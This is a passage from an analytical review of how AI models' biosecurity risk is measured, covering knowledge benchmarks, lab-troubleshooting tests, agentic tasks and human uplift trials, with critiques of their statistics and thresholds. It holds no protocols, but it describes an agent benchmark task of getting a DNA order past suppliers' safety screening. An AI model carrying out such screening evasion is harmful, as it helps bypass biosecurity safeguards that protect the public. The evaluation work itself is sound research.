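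Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) then ran the prompts through one frontier model, had people evaluate its responses and analysed the risk those responses posed. They concluded that the benchmark is a viable and rapid way to assess a model's biosecurity risk and identify where that risk comes from. The pilot supports the claim that the procedure works, but gives weaker support to the claim that it assesses biosecurity risk. Testing a single model cannot show whether models that score worse are more dangerous, and the judgement that a prompt reveals uplift came from the people who selected it, not from users who tried to use the answers.

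This benchmark also raised the problem that WMDP set out to solve. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes the finished set as about 1,000 prompts and says that its release was conditional on a review of whether the contents were themselves hazardous.

### From knowledge to harm

Using WMDP to measure risk depends on the assumptions that a model that can answer questions about closely related material can also answer questions about the hazardous material, and that a model that can do the latter can help someone do harm.

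Li and colleagues tested whether scores on the public questions predict scores on the 122 biology questions they had withheld. Zephyr-7B scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, and after unlearning it scored about equally badly on both. This is good evidence, especially since the unlearning method never used the withheld questions. But it comes from one small model, tested only before and after unlearning, and the same writers produced both sets of questions in the same format.

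This experiment compares one set of multiple-choice answers with another, and nobody in it used a model to attempt anything. It therefore does not demonstrate that models with lower WMDP scores "are less capable for malicious use", although the paper cites it elsewhere as doing so.

The paper relies on argument for the second assumption. The usual objection is that attackers are held back more by a lack of equipment and materials than by a lack of knowledge. Li and colleagues reply that automation and outsourcing may ease those constraints, that some knowledge helps a person get around them, and that an attacker who knows of a worse threat could do more damage even if the practical obstacles stay the same. These are fair reasons to keep measuring knowledge, but they do not establish how much the danger increases when a test score rises by ten points.

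Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND. They argue that existing models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon, citing examples of the guidance models gave. But they too want better benchmarks, based on the structure of the tasks an attacker would have to complete. Someone can therefore think the risk is already serious and still regard knowledge scores as a poor measure of it.

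Results from newer models also suggest that a model can stand out more on knowledge tests than on practical tasks. In its April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5, SecureBio found that the model beat every expert score on its fixed question sets and ranked at or near the top of all models tested. On biosecurity-relevant tasks that the model had to carry out on a computer, it did well but did not surpass other leading models.

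The most direct evidence against treating test scores as a measure of practical ability comes from a trial run by the research group Active Site, in which novices worked in a physical laboratory with either mid-2025 models or the internet alone. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reported that the novices with AI had no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks, although models already outscored experts on many knowledge tests. The group with AI did have more success at 16 of the 17 steps, so the trial does not show that the models' knowledge was useless, but it does show that nobody could have predicted the size of the benefit from the test scores.

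## Tests of laboratory troubleshooting and the passing of expert scores

Much laboratory work consists of finding out why an experiment failed. A biologist whose cells have died has to review dozens of small choices, and the written procedure rarely shows which ones mattered. This takes what researchers call tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people usually learn by doing the work.

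Many people in biosecurity expected a lack of this know-how, more than a lack of facts, to stop a novice from making a weapon. Jia, Bostock and Mak write in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that people often cite this barrier for reassurance, and warn against relying on it. If the barrier is real, a model that can supply practical know-how is more dangerous than one that can only recite facts. OpenAI chose its tests for the High threshold on this reasoning. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) hypothesises that learning wet-lab skills, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting", is one of the main bottlenecks to creating a known severe threat.

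Some laboratory know-how is physical skill, such as handling delicate cells without damaging them, which a written test can't measure. But test writers can measure diagnosis by describing what someone did and what resulted, then asking what went wrong. A novice stuck in a laboratory would probably type much the same thing into a chatbot.

### Finding the fault in a protocol

ProtocolQA, from the research organisation FutureHouse, was an early test of this kind. It is the troubleshooting part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology benchmarks from July 2024 that also covers tasks such as interpreting figures. The question writers take a common published protocol for harmless work and put a serious error into it. They then describe the result of following the altered version and ask how to fix the procedure.

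The original questions are multiple choice, so a model's score is the share of questions on which it picks the right correction. As with WMDP, listing the options makes the questions easier for the model.

OpenAI removed that help by rewriting 108 of the questions to require a short written answer. It then gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The scientist at the 80th percentile scored 54%, so most of the group found the right fix for about half the questions or fewer. OpenAI compares its models with that 80th-percentile score.

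Because the protocols are public, a model may have read the correct version during training and may notice the error by comparison. OpenAI built another test, TroubleshootingBench, to prevent this. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 procedures they had personally used, significantly changing several steps of any that came from a publication. For each procedure they wrote three questions, 156 in all, about subtle or realistic mistakes in carrying it out. Other experts reviewed the questions. Twelve more scientists then took the test, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%.

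OpenAI also has a private set of 60 multiple-choice questions, built with Gryphon Scientific. The answers are meant to be unavailable in print, so that someone would have to know people in the field or have tried the procedure. The human comparison is a consensus score of 80%, which OpenAI gets by taking the most common expert answer to each question. A consensus usually scores higher than the individual experts because their mistakes partly cancel out. If five experts each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 68% of the time.

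### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known troubleshooting test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025. Mueller and Donoughe call it the organisation's flagship work of that year. Its 322 questions combine text with images and cover practical problems in virology laboratories. Virologists with PhDs wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work.

OpenAI runs a set of 350 such questions from SecureBio. Each presents a detailed laboratory situation, sometimes with a picture, followed by four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. There are 16 ways to mark four statements true or false and 1,024 ways to mark ten, so a random guesser would score about 6% at best, compared with 25% on WMDP.

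SecureBio gave the test to 36 expert virologists, and each of them received questions matched to their own specialty. Virology is a broad field, and a person who has spent a career on one group of viruses may never have used the methods that another group requires. A general examination would have made the experts look weaker than they are. Even on their own ground they averaged only 22.1%. (SecureBio's more recent charts put the figure at 21.6%.)

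Much of the reason that average is so low for specialists is the scoring rule, which gives credit for a question only if the person judges every statement in it correctly. If a person judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting credit for a question with *n* statements is *q*ⁿ. With six statements per question, an expert who judges 78% of statements correctly gets credit for only 22% of the questions, while a model that judges 92% correctly gets credit for 61%. Real statements are not independent, so these figures are only illustrations, but they show how the rule can turn a moderate difference in judgement into a very large difference in score.

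OpenAI's o3, released the same month as the test, scored higher than 34 of the 36 experts (94%). SecureBio had matched the questions to the experts' specialties, so virologists working outside their fields cannot explain the result.

### Beating most experts and being right most of the time

The figure in "beat 94% of the experts" is the share of experts whom o3 outscored, not the share of questions it answered correctly. A percentile depends on how well the experts did, so a modest score can give a high percentile on a test this hard. According to OpenAI's account of SecureBio's data, the expert at the 78th percentile answered 30.8% of the questions correctly.

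Percentiles exaggerate small gains in the middle of the expert group and miss any gain beyond the best expert. For example, if ten experts score 10, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24, 27, 31 and 38%, a model that scores 19% beats four of them and one that scores 25% beats seven. That six-point gain raises the model from the 40th percentile to the 70th because the experts' scores are close together in that range. Models that score 39% and 61% both beat all ten experts, so they get the same percentile even though the second answers far more questions correctly.

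Once o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists, the percentile had little room to rise, and the share of correct answers became the more useful measure. That share has kept rising. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model scored 57.8% in SecureBio's testing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% in the autumn. SecureBio has also written a second version of the test that is harder to answer through shortcuts, such as clues in the wording. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra did equally well on this version, so shortcuts probably do not explain the high scores.

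Small differences between models' scores still call for caution, because two testers using closely related questions got results two points apart for the same model. OpenAI measured 55.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model of July 2026, on the 350 questions, while SecureBio's best result for Sol on the VCT was 53.5%. The three-point gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is not much larger than that gap.

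The share of correct answers is also a better guide to what a user would get. A user who gave such problems to a model scoring 61% would get a flawed answer to about two in five, though the flaw might be a single misjudged statement. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that models also often gave wrong advice to the novices in Active Site's 2025 trial.

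### Which expert scores models have passed

A result on one test might reflect a peculiarity of its questions or its expert panel. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) reduced that concern by comparing models with experts on several benchmarks and finding the result given in its title. Different people wrote those benchmarks in different formats, so a flaw in any one of them could not explain the whole pattern.

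"Expert level" means something different on each test. On the VCT, the average expert scores about 22%, and OpenAI's stricter reference point, the estimated 80th percentile of experts, is 31%. On ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of a much smaller group. With 12 people, that figure depends on roughly the third- and fourth-best scores, so one exceptional or careless participant could shift it noticeably.

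The next table gives OpenAI's results from July and September 2026, except the VCT scores, which come from SecureBio's testing. Questions the model refused count as correct in the tacit-knowledge scores and are left out of the VCT scores.

| Test | Human comparison | Best GPT-5.6 model | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% (80th percentile of 19 experts) | 43.5% | 41.4% |
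| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 experts) | 48.0% | 48.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% (consensus of experts) | 84.1% | 90.0% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% (average of 36 experts) | 53.5% | 57.8% |

Models still score below a strong human expert on ProtocolQA, the oldest of these tests, even though its protocols are public and memory ought to help. The two models' scores differ by only two or three questions out of 108, which chance could easily produce, but both are more than ten questions short of the experts' 54%. One possible reason is that a written answer has to identify the error the question writer put in, so another plausible explanation of the failed experiment would earn nothing. Or the models may be worse at producing a diagnosis than at recognising one. But models have passed the expert score on TroubleshootingBench, which also requires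 written answers, so the format cannot be the whole explanation.

Some of these scores depend heavily on how the evaluator counts refusals. On the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, GPT-6 Astra's unadjusted score was 63.3%, equivalent to 38 correct answers. OpenAI gets 90% by counting every refusal, and every answer that deliberately withheld something, as a success. Leaving out refused questions, as SecureBio does, would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. The unadjusted score is below the experts' 80%, while both adjusted scores are above it.

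OpenAI believes that the multiple-choice set may be saturated and that TroubleshootingBench may be close to it, and is considering retiring both. Saturation is easier to accept at a score of 90% than at 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below the older GPT-5.5 on TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI suggested was due to saturation or random variation. Newer models may also not have become better at this kind of problem, which would be a reason to keep the test. OpenAI was still using it at the end of October, when the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) listed TroubleshootingBench alongside ProtocolQA and a virology troubleshooting test.

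### Marking a whole plan

Even a hard troubleshooting question covers only one problem, which someone else has already chosen. A novice would also need a plan. In December 2024, the UK AI Security Institute published a way to test planning.

In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink argue that short questions do not show whether a model can plan a complex experiment or guide a person through it. They add that specialists invent the questions, so nobody knows whether a real user would need the answers. They also argue that an average score across all of biology can hide a narrow field in which a model is very strong. They consider human uplift studies the best measure, but too slow and expensive to repeat for each new model.

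In a long-form task, the model must instead write complete instructions for reaching a goal. One of AISI's examples is genetically modifying a petunia to resist a pesticide, without letting the change spread to other plants. AISI expects a perfect answer to take a human expert several hours. The model may work from memory, search the web or receive a set of papers chosen by experts. In some runs, it also gets follow-up questions or criticism from a second copy of itself and can revise its plan.

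Another language model then grades the plan from 0 to 10, using a marking scheme that specialists wrote for that task. A plan that scores below 5 lacks something fundamental and would fail as written, while a plan at 5 or above counts as feasible. Each score requires everything the lower scores require and more. The grader works upwards and stops at the first missing requirement, so an otherwise excellent plan with one early omission gets the same low score as a poor one. AISI therefore also awards partial credit for each correct element. It grades every plan ten times and takes the median.

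On the petunia task, the grader judged 86% of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible, and 61% of those from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The selected papers raised Claude's score by 30% but had little effect on o1-preview's, which suggests that access to information no longer limited the stronger model.

These percentages are probably too high. Human specialists regraded a small sample of the plans that had passed and lowered the scores of more than 70% of them. They often disagreed with the automatic grader over one requirement, which it applied more leniently. The specialists were using the same marking scheme, so this was mainly a grading failure, not a dispute about biology. But Pencharz and colleagues were unsure whether the requirement made much difference to a plan's chance of success. The grader can also score a plan too low if it uses a sound method that the scheme doesn't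 cover.

AISI had no human scores for these tasks in 2024, so it could not tell whether 86% was better than a specialist would score. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a year later, compared models with PhD-level experts on protocol-writing tasks in biology and chemistry. Pencharz and colleagues also noted that a written plan involves no trial and error, so even with better grading, a high score may not predict how much a model would help in a laboratory, where people have to recover from failed experiments.

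### From answers to completed work

In all of these tests, the model writes text for a person to read. An AI agent is a model that can also use tools, for example to run programs or search the web, and work through many steps towards a goal. Testing only its written answers could miss much of what it can do.

SecureBio, which licenses some of its tests to AI developers, built the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) to fill this gap. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks that combine biology with programming. The agent designs pieces of DNA that fit together into a longer sequence, tries to get a DNA order past suppliers' safety screening, and writes a program for a liquid-handling laboratory robot. Software checks the results against fixed criteria, which avoids the grading problems of long-form tasks.

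The experts had PhDs or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of practical molecular biology and two years of programming. They worked without AI help, had up to five hours for each task, and averaged 33% on the DNA design task, 22% on the screening task and 20% on the robot task. Liu and colleagues report that every model they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks.

This headline can apply only to the models that answered, because three of the eight refused every attempt at the screening task. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on DNA design but refused more than half of the attempts, and Liu and colleagues mark such results as low-confidence. The human scores also reflect programming skill as much as skill in biology. Some of the experts' errors were faults in their code, and a biologist who cannot program the robot may still be able to join DNA by hand.

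Unlike most benchmark authors, Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. A person set up the equipment, described it to OpenAI's o4-mini-high and passed back any error messages, but did not correct the program. The robot assembled the DNA in all three attempts, and sequencing confirmed the results. Three runs of a standard procedure with a commercial kit are a small sample, but they show that, for this one skill, success in simulation carried over to the physical task. The model did better than in simulation, probably because in the laboratory someone always showed it the errors.

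Models did worst on the screening task, the only one of the three with no published method to follow. SecureBio has since made a harder version. Without their biological safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.6% on it, GPT-6 Astra 72.8% and GPT-6.2 Astra 69.8%, so the newer models were not clearly better. SecureBio's specialists were unsure whether the first answer to earn full marks would be practical.

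Another SecureBio benchmark, ABLE, tests whether agents can use specialised AI tools for designing proteins. Mueller and Donoughe write that, as of early 2026, agents could use the tools effectively but were inconsistent at applying what they knew across a multi-step design process.

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a paper AISI published in October, tests whether an agent can build a biological design tool itself. A developer may restrict access to a tool that could be misused, but the restriction protects little if an agent can recreate the tool from a description. The researchers gave coding agents training data, limited information about a published tool and a fixed budget of time and computing power, but no internet access, then measured how well the rebuilt tool worked on data the agent had not seen.

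The agents reproduced some tools well but had limited success with a highly complex one. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also found moderate evidence of memorisation, possibly because the models had seen the code of open-source tools during training.

SecureBio runs ReproBAIT in its pre-release assessments and measures results against the performance of the published tool. GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, so some of its versions were better than the originals. Scores from different reports may not be comparable. OpenAI's July card gives 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its September card gives 69% for the same model "across the same six tasks" as GPT-6 Astra, which scored 83%. The most likely explanation is that the set of tasks changed. Astra was 14 points better than Sol on matching tasks, but would appear slightly worse if its September score were compared with Sol's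 July score.

### Where models still fail

Models' clearest remaining weakness is in work with real research material. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes a set of 750 tasks from drug discovery and related research, contributed by 173 scientists. A model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points in a detailed marking scheme. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences, passed 36.1% of the tasks in June, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5.

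Its pass rate was 45.1% on text-only tasks and 28.1% on tasks with files or web links. Models had trouble extracting information from complicated figures and large sequence files and using it in their answers. GPT-Rosalind passed only 14.8% of the tasks that required a numerical answer, though stricter marking may explain some of those failures, because a small calculation or formatting error can cause an exact answer to be marked wrong. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half of the available points on average but passed less than a fifth of the time. In these cases it had often found relevant evidence but then missed a constraint or failed to reach a usable decision. The announcement includes no scores for human scientists, so it is unclear whether 36.1% is above or below expert level.

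In November, OpenAI introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks in which an agent has to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that other benchmarks use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, which tend to be clearer than the ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday work. Neither this benchmark nor LifeSciBench measures misuse. But anyone who asks a model about a failed experiment will have the same sort of untidy evidence, whereas the evidence in the VCT's carefully written scenarios is already largely sorted.

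Judgement over long tasks is another weak point. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio concluded that the model could give substantial uplift to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. It also found important limitations in the model's judgement, its communication and its decisions involving risk.

Evaluators are now trying to test such work from beginning to end. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Sequitur Research simulated several weeks of work in an advanced laboratory. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, with no human guidance once the run had started. It had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. Turner quotes OpenAI as saying it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for how much success on this test would be concerning.

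## Controlled trials of written plans and answers

A model that scores well by itself may still be of little help to the person using it. Written trials measure this help by comparing the graded plans or answers of people who have the model with those of a control group that has only the internet.

Researchers usually assign people to groups at random, so that only chance can put most of the able or motivated ones in the same group. They also usually blind the graders, hiding which group each answer came from so that the graders' opinions of AI don't affect the marks. This blinding is imperfect because answers written with a model tend to be longer and have a recognisable style. Researchers can't blind the participants, who know whether they have a chatbot. Those without one may expect to do badly and give up sooner.

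Participants in a written trial produce only a document, so graders have to score it by judging whether the plan in it would work.

### RAND's planning teams

RAND published the first trial of this kind in January 2024. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three researchers played attackers in four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second also had a language model the report calls LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. Both models were available in the summer of 2023. Each of the twelve teams had seven weeks to write an operational plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

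Four biology specialists scored the plans' biological feasibility and four security specialists scored their operational feasibility, both from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The specialists then met for two days, heard the lowest and highest scorers of each plan explain their reasoning, and submitted final scores. RAND combined the two kinds of feasibility into a "viability" score using the geometric mean, √(biological × operational). This penalizes uneven scores, so a plan with an 8 and a 2 gets 4 rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give.

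Plans written with the internet alone averaged 3.52, and those written with a model averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan reached the range that RAND called satisfactory.

The data are too imprecise to support Mouton and colleagues' conclusion that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models of the time could help with. RAND published each team's score, and a standard calculation from those scores gives a 95% interval for the effect of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points on the nine-point scale. The trial therefore could not rule out that a model improved plans by most of a point or made them considerably worse.

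Differences between the teams mattered more than access to a model. RAND added three teams with unusual backgrounds, all of which had a model. The two whose members knew little about biology or language models came last and third from last of the fifteen teams. The third, whose members were skilled at getting models to answer, came first with 5.24. However, its biology score came mostly from careful reading of academic papers. The graders also did not discuss its plan, and discussion had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

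Refusals also complicate the result. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its teams went back to search engines. LLM B refused less often, but some of its users lost time checking its answers. One team said it had got the information it needed from LLM B, yet its plan scored the lowest of the twelve, so users' satisfaction was a poor guide to how much the model had helped them. RAND tested both models with their 2023 safeguards on, so its null result is weak evidence about what they could have contributed without those safeguards.

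### OpenAI's hundred participants

At the end of the same month, OpenAI published a larger trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had internet access, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had GPT-4. The experts used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, and the students used the standard version.

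Each person worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, each about a different agent so that nobody could combine the answers into one working plan. One of its specialists graded the answers against a detailed rubric without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores, and a model checked them again.

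The graders used 10-point scales for accuracy (whether the answer included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out) and innovation. For accuracy, someone who missed an early step got no credit for later ones in that part of the task, because a real attempt would already have failed. OpenAI also recorded how long people took and how hard they found the work.

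| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

GPT-4 did not save time or make the tasks feel easier, and innovation scores were low in every group. OpenAI suspected that completeness improved partly because models write long, detailed answers, whereas people using a search engine often leave out details they have found.

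The trial cannot show that experts benefit more from a model than students do, because the two groups had different models. A simple text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The students were also older and more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

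### The argument over statistical significance

OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant, but that result depends on how one counts the tests. The company compared people with and without GPT-4 on five measures, for each of five tasks, in two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual test (*p* below 0.05) would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

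To prevent such false alarms, OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, each difference needed a *p*-value below 0.001, and none met that threshold. In a footnote, however, OpenAI wrote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not needed the correction, the difference "would be statistically significant". It did not specify whether this meant the experts, the students or both.

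There is a good case for taking the uncorrected result seriously. Total accuracy is a natural summary of the trial because it covers all five tasks and is the measure closest to whether a plan would work. The Bonferroni correction is also harsh when measures overlap, as accuracy and completeness do. Finally, the trial was meant to be a "tripwire", an early warning of danger. OpenAI pointed out that for a tripwire, missing a real danger may be far worse than raising a false alarm, which is the error standard methods guard against.

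The argument for the correction is that anyone who picks the most striking of many results will often find one that passes a significance test by chance. Testing total accuracy alone would bring back that problem unless OpenAI had chosen it as its main measure before seeing the data. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement and are easier to pass than the usual two-sided tests.

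The trial was too small to settle the question. With 25 people in each arm, a one-sided test at the usual 0.05 significance cut-off has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. For the same chance at a cut-off of 0.001, the difference has to be more than 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of people. OpenAI kept the numbers down partly for safety, because every repeat of the trial would teach more people about biological threats.

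The non-significant accuracy results are therefore better read as weak evidence of a small benefit from GPT-4, at least for experts with an unrestricted model, than as evidence that it did not help. OpenAI also called the trial inconclusive because nobody knew how large a gain would be dangerous, a problem that more participants would not have solved. As a rough guide, OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as concerning. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, but these differences were not significant either.

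OpenAI suggested that its unrestricted model, larger sample, shorter tasks and different scoring might explain why its conclusion differed from RAND's. The two results may not conflict, because a gain similar to the one OpenAI measured in experts falls near the upper end of the range consistent with RAND's data, although the studies used different scales. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, Walsh (2024) argued that both reports were so limited that they were more useful for planning better studies than as definitive findings.

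### Anthropic's trials with novices

Anthropic later used such trials to test particular models before release, and set numerical cut-offs for them. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (the report published with the models in May 2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed, which avoided the refusals that had been a problem for RAND. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

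The control group scored 25% on average, people with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reports an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4, compared with 1.53 times for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the same updated rubric. Every participant made at least one error that Anthropic classed as a critical failure.

Anthropic set two cut-offs. Uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable, and uplift of 5 times or more, "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", would create significant additional risk. Anthropic said these numbers came from its threat analysis. It acknowledged that a written trial is a much weaker test than a real attempt, which involves practical know-how, materials and persistence, but said it had kept similar cut-offs out of caution.

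The cut-offs appear in the same document as the results, and outsiders cannot reconstruct how they were derived. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025), of the research group Epoch AI, complain that Anthropic did not explain where the cut-offs came from or publish the scoring rubric. They also ask how anyone could reach the upper cut-off, since five times the control group's 25% is 125%.

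If scores stop at 100%, no group could reach the higher cut-off, because the control group's 25% limits the ratio to 4. The alternative of 0.8 would also be unreachable if "raw uplift" means the difference between the groups, since a group starting at 25% can gain at most 75 points. It could be reached only if "raw uplift" means the assisted group's own score. In practice, therefore, the lower cut-off was the one that mattered, and with this control group it corresponds to a score of 70%.

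Opus 4's 63% fell short of that, but with so few participants the gap means little. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points either way for both the control group and the Opus 4 group, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3, a range that contains both cut-offs. Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and the trial became part of its case for stronger safeguards on Opus 4. That caution was reasonable given the data, but a less cautious developer could have reported from the same numbers that its model was below the threshold.

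### Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists

Another series of trials tested whether Claude could help people who already had advanced training. Participants had to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult piece of virology. Deloitte designed the task. The rubric lists 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably make the protocol useless.

Before the trial of Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025, Anthropic registered two cut-offs. It would count either an average score more than twice the control group's or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures as an important sign of rising capability. Participants using Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as the control group and averaged 5.8 critical failures.

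The first result narrowly missed its cut-off. Dividing the assisted group's average of 0.668 by 1.97 gives a control score of about 0.34, so an assisted average of 0.68 would have been enough. The next table shows control scores calculated the same way for the two earlier models.

| Model | Score with model | Control score (calculated) | Ratio | Difference | Critical failures, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
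| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 0.10 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 0.22 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 0.33 | 5.8 |

Progress between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 seems to slow when measured by the ratio, but continues at about the same pace when measured by the difference. People in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of two, so those without a model also did better, which lowered the ratio. If the control group had scored 0.27 again, Opus 4.5's 0.668 would have been about 2.4 times as high and well past the cut-off. That comparison is unfair to the control group, because the extra time presumably helped the people with Claude as well. Whether a model passes a cut-off written as a ratio can therefore depend on how much time the organisers allow.

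Anthropic repeated the virology task for Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. The participants were biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or biodefence. Anthropic reports that the 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 people with Claude Opus 4.6. It describes the Mythos protocols as significantly better than those of the control group, which had only six members.

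The average scores are less certain because Anthropic shows them only in a chart and reports only the critical failures in the text. Outside readers of the chart report an average of 0.64 for people with Mythos Preview and either 0.37 or 0.27 for the control group, a ratio of about 1.7 or 2.4. Anthropic included the control group from the Opus 4.5 trial for comparison, so the two lower figures may belong to different control groups.

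An average of 4.3 critical failures would have counted as an important sign under the cut-off registered for Opus 4.5, but Anthropic was by then using a stricter cut-off of fewer than 1.8. It explained that the task concerns a known, published method, so only a very low failure rate would be notable. It had also warned in the Opus 4.5 card that the old cut-offs were highly conservative and might change. Both reasons are defensible, but registering a cut-off is meant to keep anyone from choosing the standard after learning roughly how well models do, and changing it between trials gives up much of that benefit.

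Comparisons between models are also noisy. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with the older Opus 4.5, who averaged 5.6 in the Mythos card. Both groups had 16 hours of working time, but the Opus 4.6 group had it spread over three days instead of four. With around ten people in each group, the schedule or chance could easily produce a difference of one critical error.

No participant in the Mythos trial produced a complete protocol, and even the best one contained two critical failures. If the graders had recorded only whether a protocol would work, nobody would have passed and the trial would have shown no uplift. The point scores show that protocols are getting closer to workable, but not how much the remaining flaws would hinder a real attacker, who could take longer than 16 hours and learn from failed attempts but would also have to carry out the protocol by hand.

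In a separate exercise, ten PhD-level biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic scenario. External graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no group working without the model. The graders compared the plans with those from earlier models, so the exercise is better evidence of progress between model versions than of the gain over using the internet.

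### What Meta disclosed

Other developers have published much less. *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's July comparison of seven developers, lists a trial only for Anthropic. The entry for OpenAI is "None" despite OpenAI's 2024 study, so the comparison probably covers only the models current at the time.

Meta's entry is also "None", although the company has run trials. Ho and Berg mention one for Llama 3 and note that it too was based on written work. When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, it said it had done uplift testing but did not report the results or the number of participants. The omission matters more for Meta than for most developers because anyone can download Llama's weights and train the model not to refuse.

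### Novices on eight sets of tasks

The strongest evidence that models help people with little training comes from outside the developers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, with all work done on a computer ("in silico"). The researchers were from Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere. The problem sets included the Virology Capabilities Test, LAB-Bench and the agent tasks of ABC-Bench.

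Participants in the AI group could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 (once Anthropic had released it) and several other models, and could check one against another. Every half hour they recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it.

In the main result, the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for novices without them. The 95% interval for this odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy was about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. With a starting point of 5%, the interval corresponds to an accuracy with models of between 12% and 27%. The gain is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, but the novices with models still got most of the questions wrong.

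People with models did better than the control group on seven of the eight sets. They scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5.1% for the control group, and 41.3% on a similar test about human pathogens, compared with 10.4%.

The exception was the longest task, a virology design problem with a limit of 13 hours, compared with an hour and a half to six hours for the other sets. People with models scored 53.4% on it and people without them 58.2%, a difference that chance could explain. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the main scientific paper behind the task, which they suspect is why access to models didn't raise scores. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If they are right about the paper, much of a model's value to a novice lies in finding the right source. But the longest task also most resembles a real project, so its result limits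 what anyone can infer from the gains on shorter questions.

### Better than experts, worse than the model

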